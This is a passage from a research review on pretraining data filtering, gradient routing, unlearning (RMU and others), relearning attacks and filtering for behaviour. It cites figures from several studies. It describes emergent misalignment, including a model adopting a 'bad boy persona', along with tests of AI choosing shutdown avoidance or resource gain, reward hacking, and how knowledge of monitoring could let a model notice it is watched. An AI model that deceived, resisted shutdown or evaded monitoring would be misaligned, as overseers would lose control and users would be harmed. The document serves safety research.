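The second row teaches the model to work without the set-aside weights, so that it still functions after they are deleted. Missed target text falls in the third row. This text can also change the other weights, but in practice it mostly changes the set-aside ones, an effect that researchers call absorption. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, suggests that once the set-aside weights hold a fact, the model can use them to predict other text about it, so training does little to store the fact again elsewhere.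 The set-aside part has to be large enough for this to work.

Shilov and colleagues checked for absorption by measuring how strongly different texts updated each group of weights in a trained model. With no masking, target text updated the set-aside weights much more strongly than harmless text did. The difference was smaller for the remaining weights, which target text still updated fairly strongly. They measured the strength of the updates but not their direction, so the result supports absorption without fully explaining it.

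### How SGTM compares with filtering

In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories stayed in the training data, while SGTM weakened more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model's English was only about as good as that of a model trained on filtered text for 80% as long.

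They also measured leakage by estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the SGTM model's prediction error on Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage rate was 965,000 / 144 million, or about 0.7%. For a filter, the rate is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on the Spanish that the filter misses.

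In the example with 1,000 target documents, 40% are left over. At that level, leakage was no more than 2% in the largest model tested, so the 400 leftover documents would have taught it at most about as much as eight documents. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than virology is from general biology.

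Their second test was closer to how data would realistically be filtered by label. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used the site's own topic classifier to label biology articles. One filter removed only these articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science because those articles contain some biology. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well on each kind of text. A good method has a high figure for biology and low figures for the rest.

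| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered baseline, because they had the same total computation but used more of it on general text. SGTM removed the most biology, but its setback on general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the computation, and its setback on related sciences was far larger than the simple filter's. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still gives the better trade-off, because it had learned less biology at any given level of performance on other subjects. A developer who mainly wants a good medical model might reasonably choose the simple filter.

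SGTM's advantage over filtering also depends on how many target documents the labels miss. In further tests with Spanish, SGTM removed more than filtering whenever the labels' recall was below 100%, especially when it was between 40% and 80%. With perfect recall, filtering removed as much and used less compute. Shilov and colleagues cite the poisoning experiments as evidence that filters will need better recall as models grow. The threshold experiments probably support this more strongly, because they measured how well models remembered facts.

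SGTM needs less training than the original form of gradient routing to produce an equally good model. The original blocks the training signal as it travels back through the network, which disturbs the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates every update normally, then discards the unwanted ones. On Wikipedia, the original method's fully trained model was about as good as the simple filter's model was 20% of the way through training.

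### Tests on larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. A developer can switch off some modules and keep others, instead of training a separate filtered model for each combination. In models with up to 5 billion parameters and with complete labels, GRAM removed about as much knowledge as filtering did.

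Roland and colleagues then hid the labels for half the training data. With all of this text treated as harmless, the filtered model matched the prediction error on the target subjects that the unfiltered baseline had reached after 85% of its training. For GRAM, the figure was 60%. So half the target text was enough to give the filtered model most of the baseline's progress, though some of that progress came from general language skills that no filter would remove. GRAM did better, but 60% is still far from complete removal. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say they have not tested this explanation directly.

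The method seems to work best from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied SGTM's masking rule to a model that had already learned the target knowledge. The rule kept new target text from changing the original weights, but did not remove the knowledge already in them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only in post-training.

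Gradient routing could make source labels more useful. A developer could label a virology journal as target text, leave the rest of the web unlabelled, and hope that what the model learns about virology from other sites also ends up in the set-aside weights. What it learns from the journal's harmless articles would go there too, so the model would lose much of it, as it would with an ordinary source filter.

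It is less clear that the set-aside weights would also learn from unlabelled text from other sites. Roland and colleagues took both the labelled and unlabelled halves of their target text mainly from the same research repositories, and all the text in the Wikipedia test came from one encyclopedia. A forum post about a virus has a different style from a journal article, and the set-aside weights might learn the journal's style more readily than its subject.

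## Is never having learned something more lasting than unlearning it?

Gradient routing works only if a developer plans the removal before training. A finished model normally has no set-aside weights to delete, so removing knowledge from it means unlearning, which changes the existing weights with a little more training. Unlearning takes far less computing than training a new model on filtered data, but most of the knowledge it seems to remove stays in the weights and comes back easily.

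### How RMU makes a model forget

Researchers who test unlearning most often compare against Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explains that RMU needs one set of text to forget and another to retain, and that it acts on the model's internal signals rather than its answers.

Let *h*(*x*) be the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for a text *x*, and let *h*₀(*x*) be what the layer produced before unlearning. RMU adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over texts *x* to forget and texts *y* to retain:

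‖*h*(*x*) − *c* *u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that *u* is a random direction fixed in advance and *c* sets how far along it the signals should go. The first term pushes the signals for every text about virology, for example, towards the same meaningless point, so later layers get little usable information. The second term keeps the signals for ordinary text where they were, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

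RMU began as a method called CUT, which pushed the signals towards those of a model told to act as a novice. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT changed weights in just three of the model's layers, which is a reason to suspect that much of the knowledge was still there.

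Unlearning aims to produce a model like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this retrained model the oracle. It is a model trained with a perfect filter. They note that researchers define the task in two ways. In work on privacy, the text to forget is part of the training data, and the goal is a model equivalent to one trained on the rest. In work on dangerous capabilities, the text to forget is a sample of the subject and may never have been in the training data. A publisher's request fits the first definition, and a safety team's aim fits the second.

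### Recovering facts without teaching them

A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer reach it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of the first case. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had truly removed the answer, the final weights would look the same, apart from chance, whichever year was correct. In symbols,

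*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, unlearn them all. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If the model could answer those too, the answers must have still been in it after unlearning.

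It could answer most of them. Deeb and Roger gave the unlearned model and the original model the same extra training, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts by the original's. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for RMU and the two other methods they tested, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. The ratio includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery, but most of the knowledge had still survived. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%, which is about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

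Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU unlearning so strong that the model scored 25% on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, they could still recover much of what it was supposed to forget.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU again only hid them, but the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy after either of the other methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns invented facts in fine-tuning, may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

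The test can detect hidden knowledge but cannot prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, reteaching some facts might not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger also note that safety does not strictly require complete removal, since making the knowledge hard enough to recover may be sufficient.

### Unlearning since 2024

Later methods have reduced the problem without solving it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate a new technique called MCU. Adding MCU to an existing method lowered the accuracy the test recovered, even when the models with and without MCU started from nearly the same score.

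*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a different way that relearning results can mislead. After a modest amount of retraining on the forgotten subjects, a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other models regained very little, but unlearning had already wrecked their general abilities. A broken model also relearns poorly, so low recovery is little evidence that unlearning worked unless the model's other abilities are checked too.

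Recovery can also spread from one subject to another. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples related to one forgotten subject fully restored the lost knowledge. Retraining on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. The two subjects share few facts, so the retraining must have undone a change that was hiding both. Unrelated samples did not have this effect.

### Facts with many connections

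If unlearning deleted separate facts, it should not matter how closely each fact is tied to others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They mapped which names appear together in the novels and in the senators' Wikipedia articles. Each question then got a score based on the names in it:

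score = sum over names of (times mentioned × 0.85^*d*),

where *d* is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry Potter once and a character two links away from any central figure once would score 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

They tried two unlearning methods on four models. The first, WHP, retrains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. The second, GA+KL, directly raises the model's error on the subject and penalises changes to its other outputs. The table shows how the score correlated with correct answers. The range covers averages across models and subjects.

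| Model | Correlation between connectedness and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before unlearning, the models were better at questions with many connections. WHP weakened this pattern and GA+KL reversed it. Shah and colleagues infer that WHP suppresses answers but leaves the routes to them intact, while GA+KL damages weights that many connected facts share.

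They also rewrote questions to change the score without changing their meaning. Naming more connected characters or events raised correct answers from 11% to 69% after WHP and lowered them from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. The extra names are also hints, which could explain part of the rise but not the fall. Oddly, after GA+KL, the highly connected questions had more correct answers before rewriting than the poorly connected ones (37% against 13%), although the negative correlation predicts fewer. The evidence that connections matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they matter.

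Unlearning also doesn't require the documents the model learned from. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini little more than the name of a subject and had it write textbook chapters for readers from elementary school to PhD level. They then used sentences from those chapters as the text to forget. With RMU, this lowered Mistral-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 67.5% to 30.9%, the same score as with papers selected by experts. The synthetic text worked less well on Llama 3, lowering the score from 71.0% to 49.2%, while the experts' papers lowered it to 27.8%. For Harry Potter, the synthetic chapters worked better than excerpts from the novels.

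Since unlearning mostly hides knowledge, these results are better evidence about how models retrieve knowledge than about where they store it. They are still evidence against the idea that any part of an ordinary model corresponds to a particular journal or website. What a model learns from a virology journal mixes with what it learns from textbooks and forums, so after training a developer cannot remove the journal's contribution from the weights as easily as they could remove the journal from the corpus.

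### Copying a filtered model's answers

Lee and colleagues tested the ideal case of unlearning, in which a model gives the same outputs as one that never saw the data. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.

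All three models now behaved alike, but when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the others. The model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models meant to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

Testing a model's answers therefore cannot show how quickly it would relearn what it seems to lack, because that speed depends on the weights the model started from.

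This suggests that a developer could make unlearning last by applying an ordinary unlearning method to a finished model and then training a fresh model to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the fresh models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The fresh model was less resistant to relearning when the first step used RMU, which had separated the two kinds of arithmetic poorly.

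Distillation avoids the hardest part of filtering, which is finding all the target text. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to judge every document. The price is that the developer must train another model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing. They replaced its weights *θ* with

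(1 − *m*)*θ* + *m* *b* *N*,

where *N* is random noise, *b* sets the strength of the noise, and *m* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). Distillation then repaired the damaged model. More damage made the ability harder to relearn but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as one trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

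The method has not yet done as well on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, it made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered scores on general knowledge by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute this to limited computing power, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

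### Teaching filtered models what they missed

A filtered model and an unlearned one can score equally low on tests of the unwanted knowledge until someone trains them further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals for unwanted text. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more when the prompt included the answer options, and filtering lowered them slightly more when it didn't.

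Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Someone who adapts an open model for harmless work could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident. *Beyond Forgetting*, however, reports that training on unrelated text does not restore unlearned knowledge, perhaps because the two studies used different unlearning methods and amounts of training.

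O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on papers about the filtered subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often sooner. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered baseline when the experiment ended, so they would need more than 305 million tokens of that text to recover fully.

Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as the target domain. They measured how much training on medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered baseline. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the result is often summarised as a tenfold advantage over unlearning, but it varied a great deal with the kind of filter:

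| Filter | Tokens needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Whole documents removed | 1.5 times as many |
| Medical tokens left in place but not trained on | 3 times as many |
| Medical tokens removed | 13 times as many |

Filtering whole documents, the option closest to source filtering, barely did better than unlearning by this measure, but RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. The RMU model started with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, but most of that gap disappeared almost immediately.

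### Adding suppression to filtering

Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a developer can go further than filtering by also training a model to do worse in the target domain. Their method, DETER, first removes the documents with the most medical content, which make up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that raises the model's error on a selection of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match the unfiltered baseline.

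| Parameters | Document filter alone | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

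At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone. Broader damage to the model does not explain the difference, since error on biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression, compared with 0.44 with the document filter and 1.01 with the token filter.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows how much unlearning adds to filtering, which was at most about 50%. It does not show that unlearning lasts longer than filtering.

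A model's error on medical papers was a poor guide to how long the effect of suppression would last. Training software keeps running averages of recent updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used one set for both in the smallest model, its error on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But the model needed almost exactly the same amount of training to recover, because nearly all the extra error disappeared within the first few steps.

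O'Brien and colleagues had less success with another addition to filtering. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed papers with false information and mixed these versions into the last stage of training. The models were slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but their scores on the target domain often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. DETER avoids this because it only trains the model not to predict the real text, without supplying replacement text.

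### The cost for protein models

Maiwald and colleagues took the ESM-2 protein model they had trained without viral sequences and continued training it on those sequences until it predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model. At 3 billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which they estimate would cost $47 to $79 in rented computing. The range is wide because they tested the largest model at only a few points.

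Recovery took even less compute in smaller models, at 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs for 650 million parameters and less than half an exaFLOP for 150 million. At 650 million parameters, the training closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins but slightly raised error on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats.

Part of the lost ability came back even without viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Only 33% of the gap closed on a separate set of measurements less similar to the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* models had learned nothing about biological threats from Wikipedia text, but the permitted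 data in Maiwald and colleagues' study came from a task almost identical to the forbidden one.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one *Deep Ignorance* training run would cost about $50. At the same price per operation, and with the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the training in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would cost a few cents at most.

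| Model | Further training | Result | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Still below the baseline on biology questions | $50 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Matched the baseline at predicting viral proteins | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, filter alone | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the baseline at predicting medical papers | Less than 1 cent |
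| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the baseline at predicting medical papers | About 4 cents |

The gap between 305 million tokens and 0.10 million probably comes mostly from what the researchers measured. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little for a model to learn medicine. But a model can learn the vocabulary and layout of medical papers from that much text, and these make the next word much easier to predict. The *Deep Ignorance* models had to answer questions about particular facts, which take far more text to cover. Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this explanation. The suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered one to match the baseline on medical papers, but by the end of the experiment the two did equally well on medical questions.

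The baselines also differ in how much they had learned. Glarou and Jaggi's largest unfiltered model had trained on about 21 billion tokens, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion. A model that has learned little medicine is easy to match. The multiples are also hard to compare with one another because Rathi and Radford's 13 is relative to RMU, while Glarou and Jaggi's 20 is relative to filtering.

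All the experiments gave the attacker good data. Maiwald and colleagues used the same sequences they had removed, which is realistic for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. O'Brien and colleagues used the papers that the WMDP questions were based on, so the training text closely matched the test. They argue that for real weapons knowledge, obtaining such text could be a bigger obstacle than getting enough computing power. Creating the WMDP collections and questions cost more than $200,000, and they cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. An attacker who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run ten thousand, but may not have suitable data.

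This favours filtering, but it is a problem for filtering by source. A developer who drops a well-known database tells attackers which data to collect, and if the database is public, they can download it. A filter that removes scattered passages from millions of pages leaves attackers no ready-made collection to download.

The experiments disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need less retraining as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. Part of the disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, which also gave larger models more data, the number of retraining tokens needed after filtering stayed at around 0.1 million while pretraining grew ninefold,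 so the share fell steeply. But larger protein models needed more tokens in absolute terms too, because filtering had removed more of their ability. It is unknown which pattern would hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Filtering is more durable than unlearning in all of these comparisons. Its advantage is more than tenfold by a strict measure of knowledge, but only 1.5-fold for whole-document filters by the loosest measure. Neither method would stop a determined group with the right data and some skill, at least with models of this size.

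### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned something in training can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but when the abstracts were provided, both the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well.

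Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. Models with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Filtering and unlearning therefore have complementary strengths, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both resisted the widest range of attacks. But no combination worked when the researchers first retrained the model and then gave it the abstracts.

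The test was easy because the answer to each question was in a single short passage. Working from a long technical source takes background knowledge that a filtered model may lack. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could repeat medical words that appeared in a question, but almost always used them wrongly. But those models were small, and a more capable one could also look up the background.

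This limit is more serious for AI agents that search the web, because they can find the missing documents themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that such an agent may add little to what its user could have found with the same search engine. That is less true of an agent that can also combine and explain what it finds. The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could train a model without virology data and connect it to a virology database only for approved researchers.

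## Does filtering remove unwanted behaviour as well as facts?

Developers also want to prevent behaviours such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or resisting shutdown. Unlike a fact, a habit such as flattering users may not be stated in any document, and there may be no particular set of documents a developer could delete to prevent it.

### Why a behaviour may have no source

One possible reason is that many examples each push the model slightly towards the behaviour. Suppose a model starts to flatter users once the total push reaches 100 units, and each of 25,000 training examples contributes 0.02 units, for a total of 500. Deleting a quarter of the examples leaves 375 units, so the model still flatters users. A better method of choosing which examples to delete would not help, because they all contribute equally. But if only 6,000 of the examples contributed, their total would be 120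 units, and a developer who could recognise them could prevent the behaviour by deleting about a sixth of them.

Alternatively, the behaviour may belong to a character the model has already learned. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of people, including villains. Later training may make the model act like one of these characters without teaching it anything new about that character.

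The best-known sign of this is emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions (described in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The AI researcher Owain Evans said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that, before misbehaving, one such model sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

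A model could learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared that narrow solution with general misalignment. The general solution fitted the training data with less error and was harder to disrupt. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it easy to learn. Deleting the insecure code would stop this fine-tuning from bringing out the villainous persona, but other training could still do so. Removing the persona would require changing the pretraining data.

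### Pretraining without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of training a model on less text about AI. Pretraining corpora contain much text about dangerous AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. If most descriptions of AI are negative, a model told that it is an AI assistant may predict that it should behave as they describe. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

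One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, a blocklist was used to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. It flagged 9.30% of the data for the main part of training and 7.88% of the data for the final stage, and repeats of other documents replaced the deleted ones. The last two models were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

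The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents only for situations like those in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the documents' effect carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

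| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed behaviour by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, even with all the negative text still in the corpus. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the positive text alone.

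A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows little preference either way. Text about AI seems to have weakened a preference for the aligned action that the filtered model had learned from other text. The test also measures what a small model predicts an AI would choose in a single short scenario. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size cannot carry out the long tasks in which serious misalignment would matter, and that they could afford only one training run for each kind of data.

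### What is left after post-training

Developers don't release models straight from pretraining, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with added text about aligned AI.

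The model that had read extra text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. An earlier version of the experiment, which added less of this text and only in the last stage of training, had the opposite result. Without any special prompt, the model given the extra text chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the unfiltered model. The effect of bad examples evidently depends on when the model reads them and what training follows.

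Filtering may have made good behaviour last longer. In the same earlier version, the researchers continued training the finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and coding questions. The unfiltered model returned to roughly its rate of misalignment from before post-training, while the filtered model did not get worse. This resembles the finding that filtered models still lack knowledge of biological threats after ordinary further training, although here the harmless training changed behaviour rather than knowledge.

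### The case against removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues do not recommend removing AI discourse from pretraining data. Their most practical reason is that adding synthetic examples of good behaviour works better and does not require restarting training. When they added these examples only in the final 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. But adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, while filtering lowered it by only about one point.

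They also doubt that the filtered model learned much about why an action that looks useful might be wrong. In many of the synthetic documents, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it, but the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in such situations. It would also know less about AI in general. In online discussion of the results, a member of the team worried that such a model would be worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers about the risks of AI.

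Critics have raised a related objection about reward hacking, which means cheating on a task by exploiting how it is scored. A model that had never read about reward hacking might cheat less often at first. But if training then rewarded cheating by mistake, the model would have less context for interpreting that reward and might learn a worse lesson from it. A model learns which AI actions people consider harmful mostly from the text that this filter removes.

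Toxic language raises the same problem. Developers have long filtered insults and abuse out of training data. But according to recent work by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which Tice and colleagues cite, toxic text helps a model learn to represent bad outputs, and this can make the final model safer. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model saw many examples of it early on. Tice and colleagues think this may explain why their model with extra text about misaligned AI improved so much in post-training.

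If that is right, filtering out a behaviour can backfire in a way that filtering out knowledge does not. A model that has never encountered abuse can still produce it by accident and may be harder to correct, whereas a model cannot recite a recipe it never learned.

Tice and colleagues still think filtering is useful for limiting what a model knows. For example, it could remove detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. They suggest that developers add good examples, put existing accounts of misalignment in context, and filter only especially harmful material. However, their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

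### Deleting examples from fine-tuning data

Most other experiments on filtering for behaviour have used fine-tuning data, where retraining takes far less computation. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering often works surprisingly poorly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on examples of good responses.

The two also supervised a project at MATS, a research training programme, that tested this on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its public fine-tuning data. They then chose several behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning, including telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, using bold text, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had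 another model score the answers.

Next, they used four attribution methods to rank all the examples by how much each seemed to encourage a behaviour. The first was EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used. The second compared the model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. The third used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour from a model's internal signals. In the fourth, a language model scored each example. The team deleted the top 10% of examples, and in a second round the top 25%, and fine-tuned again from the start.

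For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Fine-tuning only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems, also brought out many of the same behaviours, even though such problems have little to do with behaviours like validating someone's feelings. Removing all bold formatting from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers that used it. This result is less certain than the others because a reader's quick replication found that removing bold from the right examples did help.

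The team's best guess is that fine-tuning mostly shifted the model into the role of an assistant, and that the behaviours came with the role. OLMo 3 had already been trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning in a late stage of pretraining. When the team gave the model, before any fine-tuning, the first part of an answer, it often went on to display the behaviours. When they started from a version that had skipped this late stage, training on a narrow subject brought out fewer of the behaviours that full fine-tuning produced, which is consistent with the role coming from the late stage.

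Their fine-tuned model was a weak stand-in for a real assistant. It showed some sign of the target behaviours in 49% of its answers, compared with 98% for the published, fully fine-tuned version of OLMo 3. Small changes would have been hard to detect in such a model. The team also agrees that the experiment is not evidence about pretraining filters, since it changed only the fine-tuning data. If their explanation is right, these behaviours may originate earlier in training.

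### Why refusal was different

Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples that seemed to encourage it made the model refuse less. When the team added the top 25% of those examples to the coding problems, a model trained on the mixture began to refuse again.

Fine-tuning seemed to have taught the model two new behaviours, refusing requests and validating feelings. Deletion did not remove validation, so newness alone does not explain why deletion worked on refusal. More likely, relatively few examples teach refusal, and they are easy to recognise because each contains a harmful request and a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier research in which small amounts of safety data had a large effect on refusals and also made models refuse harmless requests.

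Luo, Wang and colleagues saw little change in refusals after a similar deletion, but they removed only 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with 10% or 25% here. If the remaining examples were enough to teach the model to refuse, the smaller cut would have had little effect.

### When one dataset causes the harm

The MATS team also checked that their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete before fine-tuning again.

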